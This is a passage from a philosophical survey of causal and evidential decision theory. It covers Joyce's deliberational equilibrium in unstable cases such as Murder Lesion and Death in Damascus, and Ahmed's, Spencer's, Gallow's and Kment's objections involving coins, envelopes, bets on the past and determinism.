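But shooting is evidence of the lesion. The probability that she shoots is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and two-thirds of that (0.16) comes from the case in which she has the lesion. Deciding to shoot therefore raises her probability for the lesion to about 0.67 and lowers the U of shooting to −16.7. Deciding to refrain lowers her probability for the lesion to about 0.05 and raises the U of shooting to 7.9, so neither act is causally ratifiable.

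Egan thinks it is clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, since she should expect a shooter in her position to miss. He also thinks that under CDT she should shoot, because shooting has the higher U on her initial beliefs. Joyce rejects both claims.

### When to act on expected utility

Joyce had set out his answer three years earlier in a talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), where he separates evaluating an act from acting on the evaluation. CDT requires an agent to evaluate her acts by their current U, but it does not follow that she should act at once. Under Joyce's Full Information rule, she should act on these evaluations only when her beliefs include all the free evidence she has about what her acts would cause.

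Mary's initial evaluation breaks this rule. She has just discovered that she prefers to shoot, which is evidence that she will shoot and so that she has the lesion. Her figure of 2 leaves this evidence out. The talk adds that an agent should be confident of doing whatever has the highest U. Mary fails this condition too, since she prefers shooting but thinks there is a 76% chance she will refrain.

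Mary treats the probability that she will shoot as evidence about the state of her brain, which determines what shooting would cause. She doesn't treat that probability as a reason in itself for or against shooting, which is the fallacy that Joyce and Levi both reject.

To describe how she should continue, Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Skyrms developed. At each step the agent calculates U for every act and also the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by her act probabilities. She then raises the probability of acts that are better than the status quo and lowers the probability of acts that are worse. One version of the rule is:

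new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

The rule works only with positive utilities, so we add 30 to each one, which does not affect Mary's preferences. Shooting is then worth 32 and refraining 30, and the status quo is worth 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48. Her probability of shooting rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252. If she keeps her views about how strongly each act indicates the lesion, her probability for the lesion rises from 0.2 to about 0.207. On the original scale, the U of shooting falls from 2 to about 1.7. She then repeats the calculation with her new beliefs.

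The process stops when learning the current utilities no longer changes her beliefs about what her acts would cause. Joyce calls this a deliberational equilibrium. In Murder Lesion it requires shooting and refraining to have the same U. If p is the probability of the lesion, then:

−30p + 10(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.25

Mary may now do either act, because she rates neither above the other. Joyce calls choosing between them "picking." He answers Egan that CDT neither requires nor forbids shooting.

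### What stays fixed during deliberation

The probability of the lesion at equilibrium depends only on the utilities. Mary's probability of shooting also depends on which of her other beliefs she keeps as she deliberates. Joyce describes two policies. In constrained updating, she keeps her beliefs about how the lesion affects choice. In free updating, she keeps her beliefs about what each choice indicates about the lesion. Applied to the 2012 numbers, they give:

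| At equilibrium | Constrained | Free |
|---|---|---|
| P(lesion) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(shoot given lesion) | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| P(shoot given no lesion) | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| P(lesion given shoot) | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| P(lesion given refrain) | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| P(shoot) | 0.275 | 0.32 |

With constrained updating, for example, P(shoot) is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275.

Joyce connected the two policies with views about free will. The free deliberator thinks the usual statistics do not apply to her if she is more inclined to shoot than most people. The constrained deliberator thinks she is no exception, so if she lacks the lesion, her chance of shooting is 10% however strongly she is inclined to do it. Joyce favored constrained updating for this case but admitted he had no principled argument against the alternative.

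Constrained updating is hard to reconcile with Joyce's earlier papers. It keeps Mary's probability of shooting between 0.1 and 0.8, so she can never become certain of what she will do. In 2002 Joyce had said that deciding normally consists in becoming certain of what one will do, and in 2007 he had said that a free agent may ignore statistics about her own choice. Free updating fits those claims better. But both policies permit Mary either to shoot or not to shoot, so his verdict on Murder Lesion is the same whichever policy is right.

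Both also leave Mary leaning toward refraining, with a probability of 0.725 or 0.68. Joyce thinks that once she reaches equilibrium, these numbers measure how strongly she is motivated to do each act after considering all her evidence, as well as predicting what she will do. She should reason her way to leaning toward refraining, but she may still shoot. This gives Egan's intuition some support, though it is odd for a theory to prescribe how strongly one should lean toward an act and still count doing the opposite as fully rational.

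### Acts one will regret

Whichever act Mary picks, she will wish she had picked the other. Under constrained updating, if she learns that she has shot, her probability for the lesion rises to 0.73 and the U of shooting falls to −19. If she learns that she has refrained, that probability falls to 0.07 and the U of shooting rises to about 7.

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that anyone who can tell in advance that she will regret a decision is not being rational. He considers decision instability a real problem for standard CDT and develops a deliberational theory to avoid it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes the theory as requiring a rational agent always to be in equilibrium, with her act probabilities then amounting to a mixed act. For example, an agent who gives shooting a probability of 0.275 performs a mixture of 27.5% shooting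 and 72.5% refraining. At equilibrium she has no reason to prefer anything else to this mixture.

Joyce agrees about the equilibrium but holds that the agent may perform either act outright. He argues that avoiding regret cannot be a requirement when she will regret every act open to her. He also denies that an ordinary randomizing device would help. If Mary decides to toss a coin, her decision gives her no evidence about the lesion, so the lesion's probability stays at 0.2 and the U of shooting stays at 2. The coin toss is worth only 1, so she would rather ignore the coin and shoot.

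Joyce distinguishes two ways the lesion could be related to Mary's pick. If the lesion influences how she picks, her pick gives her information about what shooting would cause, and she will regret any act. If the lesion and her way of picking are merely correlated, Joyce treats the inference from her pick to the lesion as backtracking, which CDT ignores, so she has no causal reason to think she picked badly. This second claim is harder to accept, because Mary would still have strong evidence that she had the lesion, and CDT normally lets evidence about the state of the world affect U wherever it comes from.

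### Objections and alternatives

Many people share Egan's intuition that Mary should refrain. Armendt thinks it comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. Mary first prefers to shoot, realizes that this suggests she has the lesion, and concludes that she should refrain. But preferring to refrain suggests that she lacks the lesion, which makes shooting attractive again. Joyce suggests that people may be reacting to the way the case is framed or to their aversion to losses. Neither explanation seems complete, because someone who has followed the reasoning to the end can still notice that people who shoot average −16.7 in the original population and people who refrain get 0. A causalist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that most of the shooters were already in a worse position when they chose.

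Armendt also thinks that CDT can answer Egan without Joyce's Full Information rule. CDT endorses whichever act has the highest U at the moment, and its endorsement changes as the agent's beliefs change. If Mary has to act before she can reflect, she should shoot. If she has to act just after concluding that she probably has the lesion, she should refrain. If she reaches equilibrium, she may do either. Joyce would accept that an agent can stop early when deliberation is costly, so the two accounts differ little in practice. People cannot calculate the equilibrium in most real decisions, and Armendt advises anyone who recognizes this kind of instability simply to pick.

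Levinstein and Soares give a different answer in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). They apply Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which evaluates the outputs of the agent's decision procedure. Suppose the trip to Aleppo costs money and Death predicts the man's choice by modeling his decision procedure. Death will then be waiting in whichever city the procedure selects, so the man should stay in Damascus and save the fare. This makes the decision stable, but causalists object, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that Death has already made the prediction.

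EDT also gives the answer Egan wants, since V is −16.7 for shooting and 0 for refraining. Joyce argues that it gets there by a faulty method, and he shows this with a variant in which shooting is better whether or not Mary has the lesion. For instance, let refraining have a utility of −35 if she has the lesion, and leave everything else the same. Shooting now dominates, but V is −16.7 for shooting and −1.8 for refraining, so EDT still tells her to refrain. The values of the two acts in each state of belief are:

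| | Shooting | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs if she shoots: P(lesion) = 0.67 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Beliefs if she refrains: P(lesion) = 0.05 | 7.9 | −1.8 |

Shooting is better in both rows. EDT ranks refraining higher because it compares the value of shooting in the top row with that of refraining in the bottom row. Joyce thinks an agent should judge all her acts from a single state of belief, the one she is in when she chooses. An evidentialist will answer that she should judge each act by the beliefs she would have if she did it. The variant has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so it won't persuade a one-boxer, but it does explain why causalists don't see EDT's agreement with Egan as a reason to change their view.

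### Whether deliberation reconciles the two theories

If deliberation can change what CDT permits, perhaps it can also bring EDT into line with CDT, as Ellery Eells had hoped. He extended the tickle defense by arguing that an agent who fully knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the state of the world from her act. In Newcomb's problem, V favors one-boxing only while the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than Lewis's threshold of 0.001. If self-knowledge makes these probabilities equal, EDT recommends two-boxing.

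Skyrms found an obstacle to Eells's idea. In his model of it, the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. Someone who leans toward one-boxing becomes more confident that she will one-box until the gap reaches 0.001. The two acts then have equal V, so she stops deliberating and is almost certain to one-box.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, removes the obstacle by letting the gap keep closing after the two values become equal. An agent can still learn about her own motives at that point, so she has no reason to stop thinking. Once the gap is below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher V, and she becomes certain that she will two-box. This requires what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks the predictor knows of some hidden influence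 on her choice, the gap may stay open and she may one-box. Even a weak influence would be enough, since the gap need only stay above 0.001.

The method is less successful when the decision is unstable. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applies it to a version in which survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and fleeing costs 1. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Then:

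V(stay) = 10x

V(flee) = 9(1 − y) − y = 9 − 10y

The two are equal when x + y = 0.9. In Khan's simplest model, x and y move toward each other at the same rate, so their sum never changes. If Death is 99% reliable about both choices, x is 0.01, y is 0.99 and the sum is 1. Both probabilities end at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the evidentialist becomes certain that she will stay. If Death is less reliable about people who flee, so that y is 0.8, the sum is 0.81 and she becomes certain that she will flee.

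Joyce's causalist ends up undecided instead. At her equilibrium, she assigns a probability of 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo. With 99% reliability and free updating, her probability of fleeing is then about 0.449. Khan gives 0.474, which does not follow from these payoffs. Under other assumptions about how x and y change, an evidentialist could also end up undecided, but she would reach the causalist's probabilities only if the two processes in her deliberation ran at exactly the right speeds. In Newcomb's problem the speeds make no difference, because two-boxing has the higher V whenever x and y are equal.

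## The dispute with Ahmed over unstable and predetermined choices, 2014 to 2026

### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Joyce's advice in Death in Damascus is to deliberate until the two cities look equally good and then pick one. In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed added an option that makes this advice look unwise. A merchant offers the man a coin toss for a small fee. If the coin lands heads, he goes to Aleppo, and if it lands tails, he stays in Damascus. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land.

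Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's calculation. Survival has a utility of 10, death has a utility of 0, and the fee is a tiny amount Δ. If p is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus, then:

U(Aleppo) = 10p

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − p)

U(coin) = 5 − Δ

The first two values always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the coin never has the highest U. But suppose Death is right about 90% of the people who choose a city themselves. Then 10% of them survive, compared with half of those who buy the toss, so V is 1 for each city and 5 − Δ for the coin. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously pay for the toss, and that CDT is false because it forbids him to.

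### The $40 envelope

Spencer gives a version with money. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. One of the boxes holds $100 and the other is empty. If a reliable predictor expected her to take A, he put the $100 in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a fair coin to decide. At equilibrium she thinks each box equally likely to hold the money, so:

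U(A) = U(B) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

U(envelope) = 40

CDT permits her to take either box but not the envelope. Many people have the intuition that she should take the envelope, and the results seem to support them. Those who take the envelope always get $40, while those who take a box almost always get nothing.

This is a "why ain'cha rich?" argument, but Rachel's defense, that Irene had better options, does not work against it. Everyone here has one box with $100, one empty box and an envelope with $40, so Spencer counts their opportunities as equal in both of Ahmed's senses. If success is a guide to rationality among people with equal opportunities, only taking the envelope is rational.

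A causalist can still ask how each person would have done by acting differently. A person who takes the envelope would have averaged $50 by taking box A, because the predictor tossed a coin to decide which box got the $100. By this test she also made a mistake, but it cost her only $10 on average. A person who takes box A would usually have gained $40 by taking the envelope instead, or $100 by taking box B.

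### Joyce's answer

Joyce replied in a 2018 chapter, *Deliberation and Stability in Newcomb Problems and Pseudo-Newcomb Problems*. According to Spencer, its two main claims are that a rational agent must reach equilibrium before she decides and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has reached it.

Joyce also complains that philosophers are often unclear about which problem they are discussing. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, finds this hard to dispute, since the contributors to that volume use the name "Newcomb's problem" in inconsistent ways. Joyce lists five conditions for a true Newcomb problem. Gallow reports the first two. The other three appear here in the form of the equivalent conditions in Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*:

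- Each act has a matching type of brain state. The agent is certain that she will perform the act if and only if she was in that state at an earlier time.
- She believes that the prediction correlates with her earlier brain state.
- The predictor fills the box according to his prediction before she chooses, and nobody can change the contents afterward.
- The predictor is reliable, and nothing she knows about herself or her deliberation gives her reason to think him less reliable in her case.
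- She is free, in the ordinary sense, to reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

EDT and CDT always disagree when these conditions hold. An agent does not face a Newcomb problem in Joyce's sense if she thinks that she might be able to act unpredictably or that her choice causes the prediction.

The label "pseudo-Newcomb" fits cases like Dicing with Death, which have a reliable predictor but no dominant act. The ranking of the acts is unstable in these cases, so a causalist has reason to wait for equilibrium before choosing.

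At equilibrium the man still has a problem, because starting to choose either city makes the other look better again. Joyce's solution is that the man picks a city through a process that does not respond to differences in utility. Joyce calls this process "inherently arational" and compares the situation to that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that cannot choose between two equal piles of hay. The man has finished deliberating by the time he picks, so his new evidence does not make him reconsider.

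Ahmed's later paper *Frustration and Delay* quotes Joyce's argument against paying for the coin. At equilibrium, the man is 50% confident that going to Aleppo would certainly save him and 50% confident that it would certainly kill him. The coin offers a known 50% chance of survival. Unless he prefers known chances to unknown ones, he should think the two options equally good, so buying the toss would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

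Joyce suggests that people who think the man should pay for the coin in Ahmed's case have a different decision in mind. In Ahmed's case, the man chooses among Aleppo, Damascus and the coin. In the other, he chooses between the coin and picking a city himself later. CDT treats a future act as a possible result of the present choice and values it by the evidence it gives. If Death is 90% reliable, a later pick is then worth only 1, so the man should pay for the coin in this second case.

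### Whether a pick is already a future act

Gallow finds this defense compelling but doubts that CDT should treat the two decisions differently. In Gallow's example, the agent must drink from one of two vials, and a predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the one he expects her to choose. She has a 40% chance of surviving if she picks a vial herself and a 50% chance if she lets a coin decide. When she finishes deliberating, her pick is still in the future, whether she makes it a moment later or after deliberating again, and it is equally likely to kill her in both cases. Gallow sees no reason to evaluate it as a future act in one case but not in the other.

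Joyce can answer that picking is not one of the agent's options in the first case. Her options are the left vial, the right vial and the coin, and she thinks each vial gives her a 50% chance of poison. But then CDT recommends something that is not among her options and that she should refuse if it were. This seems a serious problem. Joyce needs picking to get the agent out of equilibrium, yet he evaluates only the acts it might produce and not the process itself, which she knows is biased toward poison.

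Lu defends CDT by questioning whether Death could predict a pick at all. If Death relies on the man's past behavior, he has little evidence, because the man has never been in this situation. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation ends at the same 50-50 equilibrium and does not reveal which city he will pick. And if the man can randomize in his head, or toss a coin of his own, he has no reason to pay the merchant. These points make Death's 90% record hard to explain, but a pick can feel random to the person who makes it and still depend on facts about his brain that someone else could detect. Gallow's example also needs only 60% accuracy.

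Lu suggests that the intuition in favor of paying comes from a different kind of case. A soccer player faces a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's movements. The player has a gadget that randomizes the direction of his kick but leaves a small scar. He should use it, because it stops the goalkeeper from reading him. In a second version, the goalkeeper predicts the kick when the player steps onto the field and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget is now pointless, and that Dicing with Death is like this version. An evidentialist will disagree, because a player who chooses his own direction still scores only 1% of the time, while one who uses the gadget scores half the time.

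### What the equilibrium approach gives up

Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes another of Ahmed's arguments against causalists who try to accommodate intuitions about unstable cases. It starts from Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths and is confident that she is not one, but pressing the button would be evidence that she is. Intuitively, she should not press it. Suppose that a second button does the same thing for a small fee, and that pressing it is not evidence of anything. CDT ranks pressing the second button above doing nothing, and pressing the first above pressing the second because the first is free. If preferences are transitive, CDT must also rank pressing the first button above doing nothing.

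Weirich replies that a causalist can reject transitivity here, because adding or removing an option may change the grounds for preferring one act to another. This fits Joyce's view that the man should refuse the coin in one decision and buy it in another. Rejecting transitivity also makes it harder to rank acts by comparing them in pairs.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow identifies a related drawback. The Sure Thing Principle applies when an agent's choice has no effect on whether E is true, and two acts are equally rational if E is false. She can then compare the acts by supposing that E is true. For example, someone betting on whether the world will end tonight can ignore the possibility that it will, since nobody could collect their winnings if it did. Standard CDT satisfies this principle.

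Gallow calls a decision theory stable if its ranking of acts never depends on act probabilities. He proves that no stable theory can satisfy the principle if it also meets two modest requirements. The theory must reject any act whose best possible result is worse than a fixed amount that every other act is sure to exceed. It must also let a risk-neutral agent treat an expected $50 like a certain $50. Joyce's 2012 theory is not stable, because its advice can depend on where deliberation starts, but Gallow notes that it violates the principle too. This should matter to causalists because the dominance argument for two-boxing relies on similar reasoning. Joyce's theory still recommends two-boxing, but he cannot defend that recommendation by appealing to the principle in its general form.

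Gallow's reason for wanting stability also applies to picking. He thinks a permission that disappears whenever someone uses it is not a real permission. The man in Damascus may pick Aleppo, but once he does, Aleppo has the lower U.

### Refusing a free $1,000

In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed replaces the coin with an offer of money. One of two boxes, A and B, holds $1,000,000, and the other is empty. The agent can take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected one of two signatures, each of which makes her very likely, with chance c, to eventually take a particular box. The experimenters have put the million in the other box. Accepting the $1,000 gives her no evidence about her signature and does not affect which box she will eventually take.

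If p is her probability that the million is in A, then:

U(A) = 1,000,000p

U(B) = 1,000,000(1 − p)

U(delay) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c)

With c at 0.99, delaying is worth 11,000. The values of the two boxes add up to a million, so at least one is worth 500,000 or more. Under CDT, she should therefore refuse the $1,000 whenever c is above 0.501. The result doesn't depend on whether she reaches equilibrium, so it applies to Armendt's version of CDT as well as Joyce's.

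Ahmed argues that CDT tells a causalist to refuse the money, because she cannot bind her future self. CDT treats her later choice as something to predict, and she predicts that she will choose the empty box. This is his reply to the objection that if she now thinks B is the better box, she will still think so in five minutes, and could take it then and be $1,000 richer. Joyce's argument against paying for the coin does not help here, because the boxes will be just as good a gamble in five minutes as they are now, and she will have an extra $1,000.

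A causalist can question the claim that delaying makes no difference. That is true compared with what the agent would probably do anyway, but if her signature indicates B, taking A now would get her the million, while delaying would probably lead her to take B and get only $1,000. This explains the calculation but doesn't make the advice more attractive. She doesn't know which signature she has and is 99% sure that any box she takes will be empty, so if she follows the advice, she gives up $1,000 for a gain she doesn't expect to get.

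Ahmed compares his case with Spencer's Two Rooms, in which an agent can pay $5 to commit to taking the $40 envelope before she faces the usual three options. If she knows she will follow CDT, she expects to take a box and probably get nothing, so she pays and ends up with $35, though she could have had $40 by taking the envelope without paying to commit. Unlike Ahmed's argument, Spencer's assumes that the agent knows she will follow CDT later.

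### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better, and Ahmed's 2014 book uses another two-stage case to turn this complaint against causalists. The first stage resembles Newcomb's problem, but the visible box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before opening it, the agent must bet on the prediction. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

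| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is 80% reliable, betting "right" gains $5 on average and betting "wrong" loses $5, so a causalist will bet "right" whatever she did in the first stage. But one-boxing and betting "right" always pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting "wrong", and two-boxing and betting "right" always pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting "wrong", so the causalist could have done better either way. Ahmed accepts that this is also true of evidentialists. He wants to show that the complaint that an agent could have done better does not favor CDT.

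Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only her present act, so she can apply the principle to single acts without applying it to sequences. This is consistent with Joyce's treatment of future acts, but it means a causalist can no longer say in general that it is irrational to do something one knows to be worse than an available alternative.

Neal argues instead that the case could arise only by fantastic means. A causalist who compares whole strategies rules out the two that involve betting "right", since each is always $50 worse than another strategy. If she leans toward one-boxing, she expects the predictor to have foreseen it, so two-boxing and betting "wrong" looks best at $175. Once she leans toward two-boxing, that strategy looks likely to lose $25, and one-boxing looks better again. Neal thinks she will keep switching until time runs out, so her final choice will be effectively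 random. To predict it with more than 75% accuracy, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail. Neal argues that she could not then tell whether she was the real agent or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, CDT would recommend one-boxing and betting "right", for about $125.

But a causalist who considers the stages in turn does not keep switching. She knows that she will bet "right". If she thinks the predictor expected one-boxing, she one-boxes, and this makes her more confident that he expected it. An ordinary predictor might learn to foresee this. Neal's argument therefore depends on many participants choosing between whole strategies, and it does not settle whether "you could have done better" is a good objection to one-boxing.

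### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed has also proposed cases without a predictor. In Betting on the Past, Alice is confident that her choice is free but that earlier events determine it. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | −$1 |
| Second bet | $1 | −$10 |

CDT recommends the first bet, because Alice cannot affect the past and the first bet leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false. But if determinism is true, taking the first bet guarantees that P is false and she loses $1, while taking the second guarantees that P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks she should take the second bet. Weirich notes that causalists can respond as they do when Newcomb's predictor is infallible: if P is false, the second bet would have lost her $10.

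Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* agrees with Ahmed about this case and discusses another about the laws of nature. An agent is almost certain that a deterministic principle L is a law. She must either assert L or deny it, and she gets one unit of utility for saying something true. Asserting L seems the obvious choice, but on the usual causalist way of evaluating conditionals, it is never better than denying L. Suppose that L is true and that she is going to assert it. If she had denied it instead, given the same past, L would have been false, so her denial would have been true as well. If L is true and she is going to deny it, her denial is false, and by similar reasoning an assertion would have been false too. Asserting L and denying it are therefore equally good if L is true, and denying it is at least as good if L is false.

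According to Kment, Joyce defended CDT's answer to a bet on the past in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. In the version he discusses, the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic law holds. If it does, the past and the laws allow only one of her acts, and Joyce says that she then has no real choice. She should therefore deliberate on the assumption that the law is false and that both acts are open to her. On that assumption, she can take the first bet even when P is true, and it is better by $9 whether or not P is true.

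Kment doubts that a determined act cannot be a real choice, since the past might determine what someone does by determining that she makes a genuine decision to do it. It is also unclear what Joyce would say to someone who is certain of determinism, because she would have no possibility left to deliberate about. Kment's most effective objection is a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
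|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

An agent who is 99% confident of determinism can expect to gain $990,000 by betting on it and to lose almost as much by betting against it. But if she ignores the possibility of determinism, as Joyce's reasoning suggests, she should bet against it to win $1. It is hard to believe that she should risk a million dollars just because her choice might not count as a real one.

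Joyce's position is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 definition of a Newcomb problem, in which the agent chooses freely even though she is certain that her act matches an earlier brain state. He could reply that a brain state may always accompany an act even if the laws of nature do not rule out the alternative. He would then have to explain why this difference matters so much to someone deciding what to do.

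Kment thinks an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with everything her decision does not affect. This gives the same answer as EDT if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, and the same answer as CDT if she is certain that they do not. If she is uncertain, she should use a weighted average of the two. Kment's rule gives Ahmed's answer about the bets and lets an agent who rejects determinism take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

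The proposal has the odd consequence that a tiny change in the agent's view of determinism can decide whether she should one-box. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past guarantees her act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this change is reasonable, because only in the second case can she infer that she will do an act from the assumption that it is possible, but a very small change in belief still reverses the recommendation.
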